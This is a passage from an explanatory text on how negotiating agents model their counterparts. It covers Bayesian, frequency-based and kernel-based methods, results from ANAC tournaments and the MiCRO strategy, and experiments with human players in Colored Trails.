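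A complete hypothesis consists of one ranking and one shape for each issue. It describes what the counterpart wants but not how it bids. To connect the two, Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the counterpart opens with its favourite contract and then concedes at a steady pace. In round t, they expect its bid to be worth

u′ = 1 − 0.05t

to the counterpart itself, which is 0.95 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 10. The probability of a bid under hypothesis h then depends on how far its utility under h lies from this path:

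P(b | h) is proportional to exp(−(u(b | h) − u′)² / (2σ²)).

The spread σ sets how closely the modeller expects the counterpart to follow the path. After each bid, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the bid is worth about as much as the path predicts.

The agent uses these probabilities to choose its bids. Among contracts equally good for itself, it proposes the one with the highest expected utility for the counterpart. It lowers its own target only when it cannot raise the counterpart's expected utility this way.

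### One bid from two different counterparts

Suppose a contract has two issues, A and B. The modeller knows which values the counterpart likes on each issue, but not which issue matters more to it, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility. The counterpart opens by demanding its best value on both issues. This bid has a utility of 1 whichever issue matters more, so the probabilities stay at 0.5. Hindriks and Tykhonov make the same point about opening bids in general.

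In round 1, the counterpart still demands its best value on A but gives up B entirely. A spread of 0.25 gives the following update.

| Hypothesis | Utility of the bid | Distance from 0.95 | Relative likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matters more | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.526 | 0.92 |
| B matters more | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.048 | 0.08 |

Neither hypothesis fits well, because both put the utility of the bid far below 0.95. But Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so the modeller still becomes fairly confident that A matters more. Its confidence depends on the spread. With σ = 0.5 the probability would be only 0.65, and with σ = 0.1 the odds would be over three million to one. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that a modeller that is too certain about the counterpart's tactics may get incorrect results.

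Now suppose the counterpart actually cares more about B. It makes the same bid so that it can later present giving up A as a sacrifice and ask for a lot in return. The bluff is risky, because if the modeller accepts the bid, the counterpart gets a contract worth only 1/3 to it. But the modeller sees the same bid as before, so it does the same calculation and again arrives at 0.92.

The modeller could add bluffing to its list of hypotheses. It might assign a prior of 0.45 to an honest counterpart that prefers A, 0.45 to an honest one that prefers B, and 0.10 to a bluffer that prefers B but bids as if it preferred A. After the same bid, the probability that A matters more is 0.76. More bids like it can never raise that probability above 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, because the bluffer and the honest counterpart that prefers A bid the same way.

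An honest counterpart can also mislead the modeller by conceding at an unexpected pace. Suppose it prefers A throughout and repeats its round-1 bid in every later round. The utility the modeller expects keeps falling, and after round 10 it is closer to 1/3 than to 2/3, so each repetition counts as evidence that B matters more. The modeller's probability that A matters more rises above 0.9999 by round 10, returns to 0.5 after round 19 and drops to 0.06 in round 20.

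The framework allows the modeller to spread its probability over several concession paths. But the modeller then has to infer from the bids how fast the counterpart concedes as well as what it prioritises, and the same bid can be a small concession from a counterpart that prefers A or a large one from a counterpart that prefers B.

### Tests and shortcuts

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the method on a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible outcomes. A dealer that used it reached an agreement worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. A dealer that assumed all the issues were equally important to the buyer reached one worth 0.78 and 0.77. Both sides did worse, at 0.64 and 0.56, when the dealer considered only its own utility in making concessions. In a job negotiation with five issues, only the agents that learned in this way came close to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of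 agreements where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

All these tests used the same opponent strategy, so they do not show how well the method works against other styles of bidding. Hindriks and Tykhonov also left the comparison between the estimated and true preferences to future work. Their results show that the estimates led to better offers, but even rough estimates can improve offers.

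The full method becomes impractical as the number of issues grows. With ten issues and five possible shapes for each, there are 10! × 5¹⁰ hypotheses, or about 35 trillion. A faster version updates the weight and shape of each issue separately, using its current average estimates for everything else. With 11 possible weights and five possible shapes per issue, it has only 160 probabilities to update.

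The shortcut works well only if the other estimates are reasonably good. In a labour dispute with ten issues and about seven million possible outcomes, the faster version still reached a better agreement than the other strategies did. But when it started without knowledge of the domain, it made some large missteps, bids that were worse for both sides than an earlier one.

### Counting repeated values

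A much simpler method counts how often each value appears in the counterpart's bids. As Baarslag and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a counterpart offers its preferred values more often and changes its demands less often on the issues it cares about. If a supplier asks for payment within 30 days in nine of ten bids but keeps changing the delivery date, the modeller infers that payment timing matters more to the supplier than the delivery date and that 30 days is its preferred term.

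Frequency counting does not need a concession path or a list of complete utility functions, and it takes little computation even with millions of possible contracts. It has been popular with entrants to the Automated Negotiating Agent Competition, a tournament between negotiating programs.

This method also fails on the stubborn counterpart from the earlier example, but in a different way. The counterpart asked for its best value on B in the opening bid, then bid its worst value on B in every later round. The modeller sees that worst value most often, so it infers that the counterpart likes it best. Since the bids on both issues stay the same after round 1, the modeller also infers that A and B matter about equally.

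Repetition can have other causes. A supplier might keep offering fast delivery, despite the expense, because it thinks the buyer wants it. The modeller would then mistake the buyer's preference for the supplier's.

### Learning from past negotiations

A modeller with records of earlier negotiations can use them instead of assuming a concession path. Coehoorn and Jennings proposed doing this in *Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs* (2004), using kernel density estimation, a statistical method that builds a smooth probability curve from individual cases.

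Suppose a supplier moves its delivery date by 7% of the possible range in round 5. The modeller looks up earlier cases in which a supplier made a similar move at the same stage, along with the weight each supplier gave to delivery. It centres a small bell curve (the kernel) on each weight and adds the curves together. The mean of the combined curve is the predicted weight. If five equally similar cases had weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6, the prediction would be 0.4.

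This lets the meaning of a concession change over time. A small concession early on may indicate that the issue is important, but so may a large one near the deadline, because the counterpart may be making a last concession to save the deal. A fixed rule would wrongly treat the large concession as a sign that the issue is unimportant. Baarslag and colleagues describe one such rule, by Niemann and Lang, which sets an issue's weight to 1 minus the share that the counterpart has conceded on it.

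Coehoorn and Jennings tested the method with simulated buyers and sellers negotiating over four issues. The buyer looked for a contract that kept its own utility constant and was as good as possible for the seller. The table shows the seller's average utility from the buyer's proposal.

| What the buyer used as the seller's weights | Early in the negotiation | Later in the negotiation |
|---|---|---|
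| True weights | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Weights estimated from past cases | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Random weights | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The ranges cover four levels of knowledge about the seller's deadline, limits and pace of concession. Early on, the buyer had few equally good contracts to choose from, so knowing the weights made little difference, and the estimates did no better than random weights. Later, when the buyer had more room for trades, the estimates were nearly as useful as the true weights. In a separate test, random errors of up to 0.1 in each weight did not significantly reduce the quality of the proposals, so the buyer's estimates didn't have to be very accurate.

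Coehoorn and Jennings prefer this method to Bayesian learning partly because it does not require a prior over the counterpart's weights. But the past cases act as a prior. If most earlier suppliers cared about delivery, the method will tend to predict that the next one does too. The cases must also include the weights of earlier counterparts, which real counterparts rarely disclose. Coehoorn and Jennings got around this by training their estimates on simulated opponents that all conceded according to the time remaining. A modeller that trains on simulations therefore still has to make assumptions about how counterparts bid when it writes the simulator.

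A modeller may instead know the few kinds of counterpart it could meet. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues that starts from a short list of complete preference profiles. For each profile, the method estimates the probability of an offer by dividing its utility by the total utility of all possible offers. Suppose there are three possible contracts, worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one type of supplier and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to another. The first type is three times as likely to propose the first contract, so if the supplier proposes it, a modeller that considered the two types equally likely is now 75% sure it faces the first type. The modeller can infer a likely ranking of all three contracts from one proposal only because that ranking was already on the list.

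### Estimating what the counterpart will accept

When the only issue is price, the modeller can skip the weights and estimate the counterpart's reservation price. In their simulations, Zeng and Sycara used a larger version of the method in the example with floors of $100 and $90. The buyer's agent considered every whole-number floor from 0 to 100, applied the same 17% norm, and treated asks as less likely the further they were from that figure. It started with the optimistic belief that the floor was probably 0 and updated that belief after each ask.

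The buyer can also use information from outside the negotiation. If it hears that supply is growing quickly, it can lower its estimate of the floor without waiting for another ask. Zeng and Sycara add that the buyer could learn the 17% figure itself, which might shrink as the negotiation goes on.

Each combination of agents negotiated 500 times in simulation. Joint utility was the product of the two sides' shares of the available gains, so its maximum was 0.25, when each side got half.

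| Agents | Joint utility | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both learn | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither learns | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer learns | 0.15 | 28 |

Joint utility was lowest when only the buyer learned, because the buyer took a larger share. Zeng and Sycara suspect that the buyer had formed a better estimate of the seller's floor and exploited it. Another possible explanation is that the buyer simply raised its bids slowly. The sellers that did not learn lowered their price by about 1.5% a round until they reached their floor or received an acceptable bid, so a buyer could have exploited them this way without estimating anything.

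Zeng and Sycara also cite Kalai and Lehrer's theorem in support of learning, but they concede that real negotiations rarely meet its conditions and may end long before the estimates become accurate.

A modeller with enough past deals can estimate acceptability directly, without inferring a floor. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Saha and Sen for a seller that names one price to each buyer, who accepts or refuses. The seller first looks for prices that buyers always accept and prices they always refuse. It then tries several prices in between, records how often buyers accept each one, and fits a smooth curve that gives the probability of acceptance at every price.

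Contracts with several issues are harder to model because the modeller can't rank them by the counterpart's preferences. In a method for negotiating with people, Oshrat and colleagues therefore use a database of past negotiators with known preferences. They assume that a negotiator would have accepted any offer they made, and use kernel density estimation to estimate the acceptability of contracts that nobody proposed. Lau and colleagues give more weight to recent bids, because acceptability changes as the deadline approaches.

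### Choosing an offer

Once the buyer has a probability of acceptance for each offer, it can multiply that probability by what it would gain from the deal. Suppose a good is worth 102 to the buyer, which can make one final offer. The seller's minimum is 60, 70 or 80, and it accepts any offer at least that high. The table shows the buyer's expected gain under two priors over the three minimums.

| Offer | Gain if accepted | Expected gain, even priors | Expected gain, priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 |
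|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| 70 | 32 | 21.3 | 25.6 |
| 80 | 22 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

With even priors the buyer should offer 80, which every seller accepts. With the other priors it should offer 70, which a seller accepts 80% of the time. If the seller's minimum turns out to be 80, the buyer gets nothing and forgoes the 22 it was sure to gain by offering 80. Offering 70 was still a good gamble if the probabilities were right.

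The second set of probabilities could come from past cases, if 30% of similar sellers had a minimum of 60, 50% had a minimum of 70 and 20% had a minimum of 80. A norm could produce the same numbers. Suppose the buyer first considers the three minimums equally likely, and the seller asks 82, about 17% above 70. If the buyer thinks that sellers with minimums of 60, 70 and 80 ask this price with probabilities of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.12, Bayes' rule gives the three minimums probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A seller whose minimum is 80 and who adds only 2 would then receive an offer of 70 and refuse.

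The buyer earns more on average by offering 70 than 80 if the probability that the seller accepts 70 is above 22/32, or about 0.69. If sellers had accepted 14 out of 20 past offers of 70, the buyer would offer 70 again, and if they had accepted 13, it would offer 80. One past answer can therefore change the choice, but a wrong choice near this threshold loses little. If the true probability is 0.65, offering 70 earns 20.8 on average, only 1.2 less than offering 80.

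The calculation changes if the buyer can make a second offer. With even priors, it could offer 70 first and go up to 80 if the seller refuses. If the seller accepts any offer that covers its minimum, the buyer earns 32 two thirds of the time and 22 otherwise, or 28.7 on average. But if the seller knows that an offer of 80 will follow and loses nothing by waiting, it will refuse 70 whatever its minimum is. The buyer then earns 22, the same as if it had offered 80 at once.

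A model of bargaining over several rounds needs to include how the current offer affects later ones. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2024) treat bargaining as a Markov decision process in which the agent learns a model of its opponent by Bayesian updating.

### Assumptions that the bids cannot test

A modeller can detect some failures of its model from the counterpart's bids. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest checking whether the probabilities remain spread over many hypotheses. If they do, the modeller is learning little, perhaps because the counterpart bids almost at random, and it may do better to hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer. But this check would have missed the model's failures with the bluffer and, for most of the negotiation, with the stubborn counterpart, because the modeller became very confident about each.

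Each method depends on an assumption that the counterpart's bids alone cannot confirm.

| Method | Prior knowledge it uses | What the bids cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning of a utility function | Structure of the domain, roles, usual pace of concession | That each bid is worth to the counterpart what the assumed path predicts |
| Frequency counting | The habit of holding on to what one values | That the counterpart repeats a value because it likes it |
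| Kernel density estimation | Past cases with known weights | That this counterpart bids like earlier ones with the same weights |
| List of known types | Complete preferences of each type | That the counterpart has the preferences of a type on the list |
| Bayesian learning of a reservation price | Norms of the trade | That this seller follows the norm |
| Acceptance rates | Past offers and the answers to them | That this counterpart would answer as earlier ones did |

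A binding choice can provide evidence that bids do not. Suppose the modeller is indifferent between giving the counterpart everything it wants on A and giving it everything it wants on B. The modeller can offer both contracts and let the counterpart pick one, with no further negotiation. A bluffer that prefers B but has pretended to prefer A gets 2/3 from the B contract and only 1/3 from the A contract. If the two will not deal again, the bluffer has an incentive to pick B, and the modeller learns its true preference, though too late to use it in this negotiation. If they expect to deal again, the bluffer may pick A to keep up the pretence, like the supplier that refused profitable test offers.

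## Tournaments between negotiating programs: does a model of the counterpart pay?

Unlike a negotiator, the organiser of a tournament between programs can compare a program's model of its counterpart with the counterpart's true utility function, because the organiser wrote that function. Researchers have held such a tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), every year since 2010.

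### How the competition works

In the standard version, two agents take turns. Each can accept the other's last offer, make a new one or end the negotiation. Both have access to the issues and the possible values for each, so they can list every possible contract. Each also has a fixed, private utility function, usually additive, that scores every contract between 0 and 1. If the deadline passes without a deal, each agent gets only its reservation value, which is often 0.

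Every entrant negotiates with the others in several *domains*, each with its own issues and utility functions. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) explains that the traditional score is an agent's average utility over all its negotiations, including the failed ones. A tough agent therefore gains from better deals, but its average drops when it fails to reach one.

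The experimenter knows the true utility functions, so they can measure a model's accuracy separately from the utility an agent gains by using it. They can also give an agent the counterpart's true utility function to find out how much utility a perfect model would add.

### What a model added to the score

In the early years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), it was unclear whether modelling the counterpart helped, since agents without a model had won. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation*, and Baarslag (2016) gives the detailed results in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*. The models come from ANAC entrants of 2010 to 2012, so the results describe the methods of that period.

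The researchers took the models out of the original programs and put each one in the same four agents, which conceded on fixed schedules ranging from stubborn to generous. At each turn, the agent listed contracts that were about equally good for itself and proposed the one its model rated best for the counterpart. The agents faced eight counterparts in seven domains, which had between 27 and 188,160 possible contracts.

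In one version of the test, the deadline was three minutes, so a slow model used up negotiating time. In the other, the deadline was a number of rounds, and computing time was not limited.

| What the agent used | Average utility, three-minute deadline | Average rounds in three minutes | Average utility, deadline in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility function | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded's frequency model | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
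| IAMhaggler's Bayesian model | 0.7178 | 7,004 | 0.7111 |
| Agent Smith's frequency model | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |

With a three-minute deadline, knowing the counterpart's true utility function raised the average by only 0.016. HardHeaded's model, which just counts how often values appear and change, achieved 84% of that gain.

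Hindriks and Tykhonov's model improved the result by 0.0074 when computing time did not count against the deadline and worsened it by 0.0048 when it did. An agent using the model got through about a third fewer rounds in three minutes, so it had less chance to try out different contracts. Agent Smith's model was the best of the learned models when the deadline was set in rounds, but it lost most of its advantage for the same reason when the deadline was set in minutes.

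The gain varied with the domain and the counterpart. In small domains, even knowing the counterpart's true utility function added only about 0.001, while in the largest domain it added 0.041. It added 0.068 against Gahboninho, a tough agent, but at most about 0.002 against counterparts that conceded steadily or quickly on a fixed schedule. It also added less than 0.002 against HardHeaded, another tough agent. Baarslag's explanation is that HardHeaded already used a good model of its own to propose efficient contracts, so a second model could add little.

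One counterpart, IAMcrazyHaggler, made random bids above a threshold. The frequency models still raised the agent's utility against it by about 0.03 to 0.04. The Bayesian models slightly lowered the agent's utility, because random bids do not follow the concession path those models assume.

### Whether accuracy leads to better deals

To compare accuracy fairly, Baarslag gave every model the same 1,395 recorded sequences of bids, each up to 5,000 rounds long. One measure was the correlation between the true and estimated utilities of all possible contracts. Another was the share of contract pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order.

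Surprisingly, many of the models became less accurate as they received more bids. A counterpart that makes concessions offers its favourite values early and less attractive ones later, so a model that counts all bids equally comes to overrate the less attractive values. The most accurate model on average, from the entrant CUHK Agent, avoided this by counting only the first 100 different bids. It did badly against counterparts that revealed their favourite values late, so a counterpart that knew the rule could deceive it.

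In a separate experiment of 44,800 matches, Baarslag installed the models in eight agents and compared each model's accuracy with the agents' utility. Utility rose almost linearly with accuracy, but agents already reached about 0.9 with a model that was 70% accurate, on a scale where 0 is the result with a model that has the counterpart's preferences exactly backwards and 1 is the result with the true preferences. Agents with the simple counting models were already close to the top. These models lost accuracy over time, but this mattered little because many negotiations ended in agreement well before the deadline. Agents with the Bayesian models did worse than agents with no model.

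The best predictor of how much a model helped an agent was how closely its estimated Pareto frontier matched the true one. The accuracy of its estimated issue weights was a poor predictor. To get a good deal, an agent needs to identify contracts that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off, and it can find many of them without knowing the exact weight the counterpart gives each issue.

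### How much of the result depends on the model

Baarslag also combined 11 bidding strategies, 24 rules for accepting offers and six options for modelling the counterpart (five models, or no model) into 1,584 agents, and ran 277,200 negotiations. The bidding strategy explained 58% of the variation in the agents' average utility, the acceptance rule 12% and the model only 4%. Interactions between the components explained most of the rest, including 9% from the combination of bidding strategy and model.

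The 4% measures how much the six options differed from each other, and the five models performed almost equally well. But agents averaged 0.72 with one of the models and 0.69 without any, a difference that Baarslag says could have separated first place from fifth in the 2012 competition. The percentage would have been larger if the test had included several bad models.

The figure also covers only models of the counterpart's preferences. The best acceptance rule in the experiment contained a model of a different kind, which predicted the counterpart's future offers. It accepts an offer if waiting is worth less on average. Suppose each future offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent. With one offer still to come, waiting is worth 0.5. With j offers to come, it is worth

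v(j) = ½ + ½ v(j − 1)²,

which gives 0.625 for two offers and about 0.695 for three. Real counterparts do not bid like this, so the agent estimates the likely range of future offers from the ones it has already received. Agents with this rule averaged 0.75, compared with 0.71 across all the acceptance rules and 0.65 for the simplest ones.

Baarslag concluded that negotiating programs already modeled their counterparts' preferences so well that further improvement would add little, and recommended working instead on predicting how counterparts bid and accept offers.

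### MiCRO, a strategy without a model

A program can also do well without estimating the counterpart's preferences at all. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, introduced a very simple strategy called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". It works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, MiCRO lists all possible contracts from its favourite to its least favourite.
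2. At each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made and how many it has received. If it has not made more than it has received, it is ready to move one step down its list. Otherwise it holds its position.
3. It accepts the counterpart's latest offer if that offer is at least as good as the worst contract it is currently ready to propose.
4. If it does not accept, it proposes the next contract on its list when it is ready to concede, and repeats a randomly chosen earlier offer when it is not.

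The agent never proposes or accepts anything below its reservation value. It needs only its ranking of the contracts, not its utility function.

Suppose a buyer and a seller both use MiCRO and there are five possible contracts.

| Contract | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| E | 0 | 1.0 |

The buyer proposes A and the seller replies with E. The buyer then proposes B, the seller D, and the buyer C. The seller was about to propose C itself, so it accepts. They have found the contract with the highest total utility, although neither knows anything about the other's preferences. If the seller had kept repeating E, the buyer would have proposed A and B and then kept repeating those two.

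De Jonge tested MiCRO against top agents from several editions of the competition. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, it consistently outperformed each of them.

When MiCRO entered the competition, it came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. MiCRO is hard to exploit, but it doesn't exploit weak agents either. Agents that do can raise their tournament average, so MiCRO's rank depends on how many weak agents take part. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants treated the choice of program as a game, with the measured average utilities as payoffs. It found that the best equilibrium was for everyone to use MiCRO, in which case nobody would gain by switching to another entrant.

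### Why the domains suit MiCRO

MiCRO counts the counterpart's concessions but does not measure their size. This is fair if both sides give up about the same amount of utility with each step down their lists. If the counterpart had a hundred contracts worth more than 0.95 to it, it could make a hundred new offers while giving up almost nothing, and MiCRO might give up much more in response. De Jonge later proved that MiCRO is optimal within a certain class of strategies under conditions that ANAC domains typically meet.

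MiCRO also needs time to make many offers. Programs that exchange thousands of offers in three minutes can get far down their ranked lists of contracts. In a negotiation with 188,160 possible contracts and only ten offers from each side, MiCRO would have proposed only its ten favourites by the deadline. Its success against other programs is therefore little evidence of how it would do against people.

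De Jonge concluded that if such a simple strategy beats the leading agents, the benchmark's two-party domains with additive utilities are too easy to show what a sophisticated agent can do, and researchers should stop relying on them. De Jonge also cautions that modelling still matters in harder domains, and offers MiCRO as a yardstick, not as a strategy for practical use. Baarslag's results fit this interpretation, because even the true utility function adds only 0.016 on average, which leaves little room for any model of preferences to improve results.

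### Three agents at the table

With three agents, a deal requires everyone's consent, and MiCRO needs a rule for whose offers to count. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues have it concede only when each of the other two agents has made at least as many different offers as it has. If it followed the more active of the two, a pair of MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while the third agent conceded nothing.

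This rule alone can cause a deadlock. Suppose two agents are waiting for the third to make a new offer. The third prefers one of their old offers to anything new it would propose, so it accepts that offer, but another agent rejects it. Nobody has made a new offer, so this can keep happening. The researchers solved this by counting an acceptance as an offer.

They tested the new version in ten domains from 2015, against the winners of the three-party competitions of 2015 (Atlas3), 2017 (PonPoko) and 2018 (AgreeableAgent2018).

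| Agent | Average utility | Average utility when there was a deal | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough to be due to chance. The best choice of program also depended on the other two agents. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, PonPoko averaged 0.918 and MiCRO 0.861. Alongside one MiCRO and one PonPoko, a second MiCRO got 0.631, less than any of the other three programs would have got in its place.

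When all three agents used MiCRO, each averaged 0.837, and an agent that switched to another program would have averaged at most 0.759. Three copies of PonPoko were also in equilibrium but averaged only 0.746, and an agent that switched to MiCRO would have lowered its average by just 0.0025.

### What the organisers decide in advance

An average over a pool of programs applies only to counterparts that resemble the pool. People wrote most of these programs to win a competition, and researchers then chose which of them to include in each experiment. For the comparison of accuracy and utility, Baarslag chose large, competitive domains and tough agents that had no models of their own, because a good model would be most useful under those conditions. The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary mix of agents and domains.

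The organisers also choose the shape of the utility functions. The models in Baarslag's experiments assume that utility is additive, which was true in the domains tested, so the experiments cannot show how well the models work when issues interact. Each negotiation also stood alone, so an agent had no reason to hide its preferences for the sake of later deals, as the supplier did by refusing profitable test offers.

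### When inferring a counterpart's goal helps

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), a paper for a conference in May 2027, varies visibility and the map in a game without bargaining. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each sees only two cells around it in thick fog, or five in thin fog. The dense map has five pieces of food close together, and the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so an equal share is 2.5 pieces on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

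The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, with and without a model of the counterpart. The model takes what the agent has seen so far and estimates the probability that the counterpart is heading for each cell. The researchers labelled the model's training data in hindsight, marking any food the counterpart reached as its goal in the preceding steps. They used the counterpart's true position even when fog hid it from the agent, and a modeller outside a simulation may never get that information.

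Both agents trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food unless it believes the other agent is closer. They then also played a forager that picks its targets at random, and a tracker that sees through the fog and tries to take the food nearest the agent. To test whether an agent was using the model's predictions, the researchers blanked them out during play. The table shows how much more food the agent with the model collected on the sparse map than the agent without one. For these results, both agents learned from rewards over three steps at a time, which made training reliable.

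| Counterpart | Fog | Gain from the model | Gain with the predictions blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against both foragers. Its preliminary training had included games by both, so the random forager was new to the agent but not to the model. Against the tracker, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the tracker's goal is the agent itself, and the agent already knows where it is going.

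Blanking out the predictions removed the gain in five of the six cases, so the agent was relying on them. The negative numbers make the predictions look more valuable than they are, because the agent had never learned to play without them. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the results for the random forager and the tracker in thick fog varied widely between runs.

When the agents learned from one step at a time, training without the model often went badly, and the model's advantage on the sparse map rose to between 0.5 and 1.5 pieces of food. Much of this advantage remained after the researchers blanked out the model's predictions. On the dense map in thick fog, for example, the gain against the greedy forager fell only from 0.57 to 0.53. There the model had mainly helped the agent learn to play, and knowing where the counterpart was going hardly mattered during the game.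 Someone who saw only the final scores would have credited the whole gain to knowledge of the counterpart. The experiment does not establish why the model made training more stable. The cause may have been the inferred goals, or just the record of past observations, which the agent without a model did not have.

On the dense map, the model added at most 0.23 pieces of food wherever the ordinary agent trained well, since an agent that loses one piece there can quickly find another. Simpler information could also replace the model when visibility was good. In some runs on the sparse map, the researchers gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the counterpart were. Against the greedy forager in thin fog, this estimate cut the model's advantage from 0.96 to 0.04, partly because the agent without the model improved and partly because the agent with it did worse. In thick fog,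 an advantage of 0.60 remained.

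## Experiments with human counterparts

A person's utility function is harder to control than a program's. An experimenter can assign points to each outcome and pay participants for the points they earn, but participants may also care how many points the other player gets, who ends up ahead, or how the other player has treated them. The experimenter does not set those preferences, and participants may not be able to describe them. Participants also make mistakes, and a session may yield only about fifteen decisions from each of them.

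### Colored Trails

Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, studied such preferences with Colored Trails, a board game designed for negotiation experiments. Each player has a piece on a board of coloured squares (four by four in this study) and a set of coloured chips. Moving onto a neighbouring square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Players often lack the chips they need to reach the goal square, so they trade.

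In the basic version, a proposer makes one offer to exchange some of its chips for some of the responder's, and the responder accepts or refuses. Each piece then moves as close to the goal as its owner's chips allow. A player gets 100 points for reaching the goal or 50 for falling short, plus 5 for each leftover chip and minus 10 for each square still to go. Both players see the board and all the chips, so each can work out how many points a trade is worth to the other.

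The way an experimenter presents these choices can change the preferences people seem to have. In one experiment, 16 people played on the board while 16 others were given the same choices and payoffs in a table. Proposers on the board offered responders an average gain of 47.6 points and kept 82.3 for themselves. Proposers with the table offered 36.0 and kept 98.0, close to the 37.2 and 100.2 that a Nash equilibrium between self-interested players would give. In a follow-up experiment, people on the board who could also look up the payoffs were about as generous as those who could not. A modeller who inferred people's generosity from choices made with the table would have underestimated it on the board.

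### Learning what a responder will accept

To predict a responder's answer, Gal and colleagues describe each offer by four numbers: the responder's gain, the two players' total gain, how far ahead of the proposer the responder would finish, and how much more the responder would gain than the proposer. A weighted sum of these gives the responder's utility u, and the probability of acceptance is

1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

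The model applies noisy rationality to a choice between accepting and refusing. Because people differ, it includes several types of responder and estimates each type's weights and how common that type is.

The researchers fitted the model to 192 games among 32 people and settled on two types of responder. Both types gave the most weight to the total gain and also cared about their own gain. One type, about 36% of responders, also wanted to finish ahead of the proposer, while the other wanted to gain more from the trade than the proposer did.

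An agent then used the model to choose the offer with the highest expected score for itself. Ten new people took part in the 21-round test. In each round, four proposers faced the same board with different responders. The participants did not know that some of the proposers were programs.

| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
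| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining agent | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent that assumes self-interest | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent that assumes self-interest makes the offer that is best for itself among those that leave the responder better off. A self-interested responder would accept every such offer, but people refused 8 of the 21. The Nash bargaining agent chooses the trade that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The learned model's lead over both agents was statistically significant at the 5% level, but its lead over people was significant only at the 10% level.

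In one game, the proposer would have had 75 points without a deal and the responder 150. The self-interest agent proposed a trade that would have left the proposer with 180 and the responder with 160, and the responder refused, giving up 10 points. The agent with the learned model proposed 170 each, as did the human proposer, and both responders accepted. The refusal has more than one possible explanation, as in the ultimatum game, but the agent only had to predict it.

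The agent also used the learned model to identify when to ask for a favour. In another game, the agent had 45 points without a deal and the responder had 170. The agent proposed a trade that would leave it with 70 points and the responder with 150, and the responder accepted the 20-point loss. The agent asked for such favours four times and people agreed every time, although the training data contained only one such case. A modeller who assumed that the responder's reservation value was their score without a deal would have ruled out these offers.

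Reciprocity matters more when people deal with each other repeatedly. Gal and colleagues designed an agent for a version of the game in which players can break their promises. The agent tracks how often its partner offers more chips than they ask for, and what share of the promised chips they hand over. The more cooperative the partner has been, the more weight the agent gives to the partner's score. The designers set these weights by hand.

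### Kindness or a mistaken belief

Proposers in Colored Trails often offer more than the responder would have required. They may be kind, or they may wrongly believe that a smaller offer would fail. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, built a model that separates the two explanations. In their game the responder may also receive a rival offer, which the proposer cannot see. The value of an offer to the proposer is

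(w₁ × own gain + w₂ × responder's gain) × believed probability of acceptance.

The weights w₁ and w₂ describe what the proposer wants. The believed probability depends on three other numbers. Two are how much the proposer thinks the responder cares about each player's gain, and the third is how good the proposer expects the rival offer to be. The proposer is more likely to choose offers with higher values, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula.

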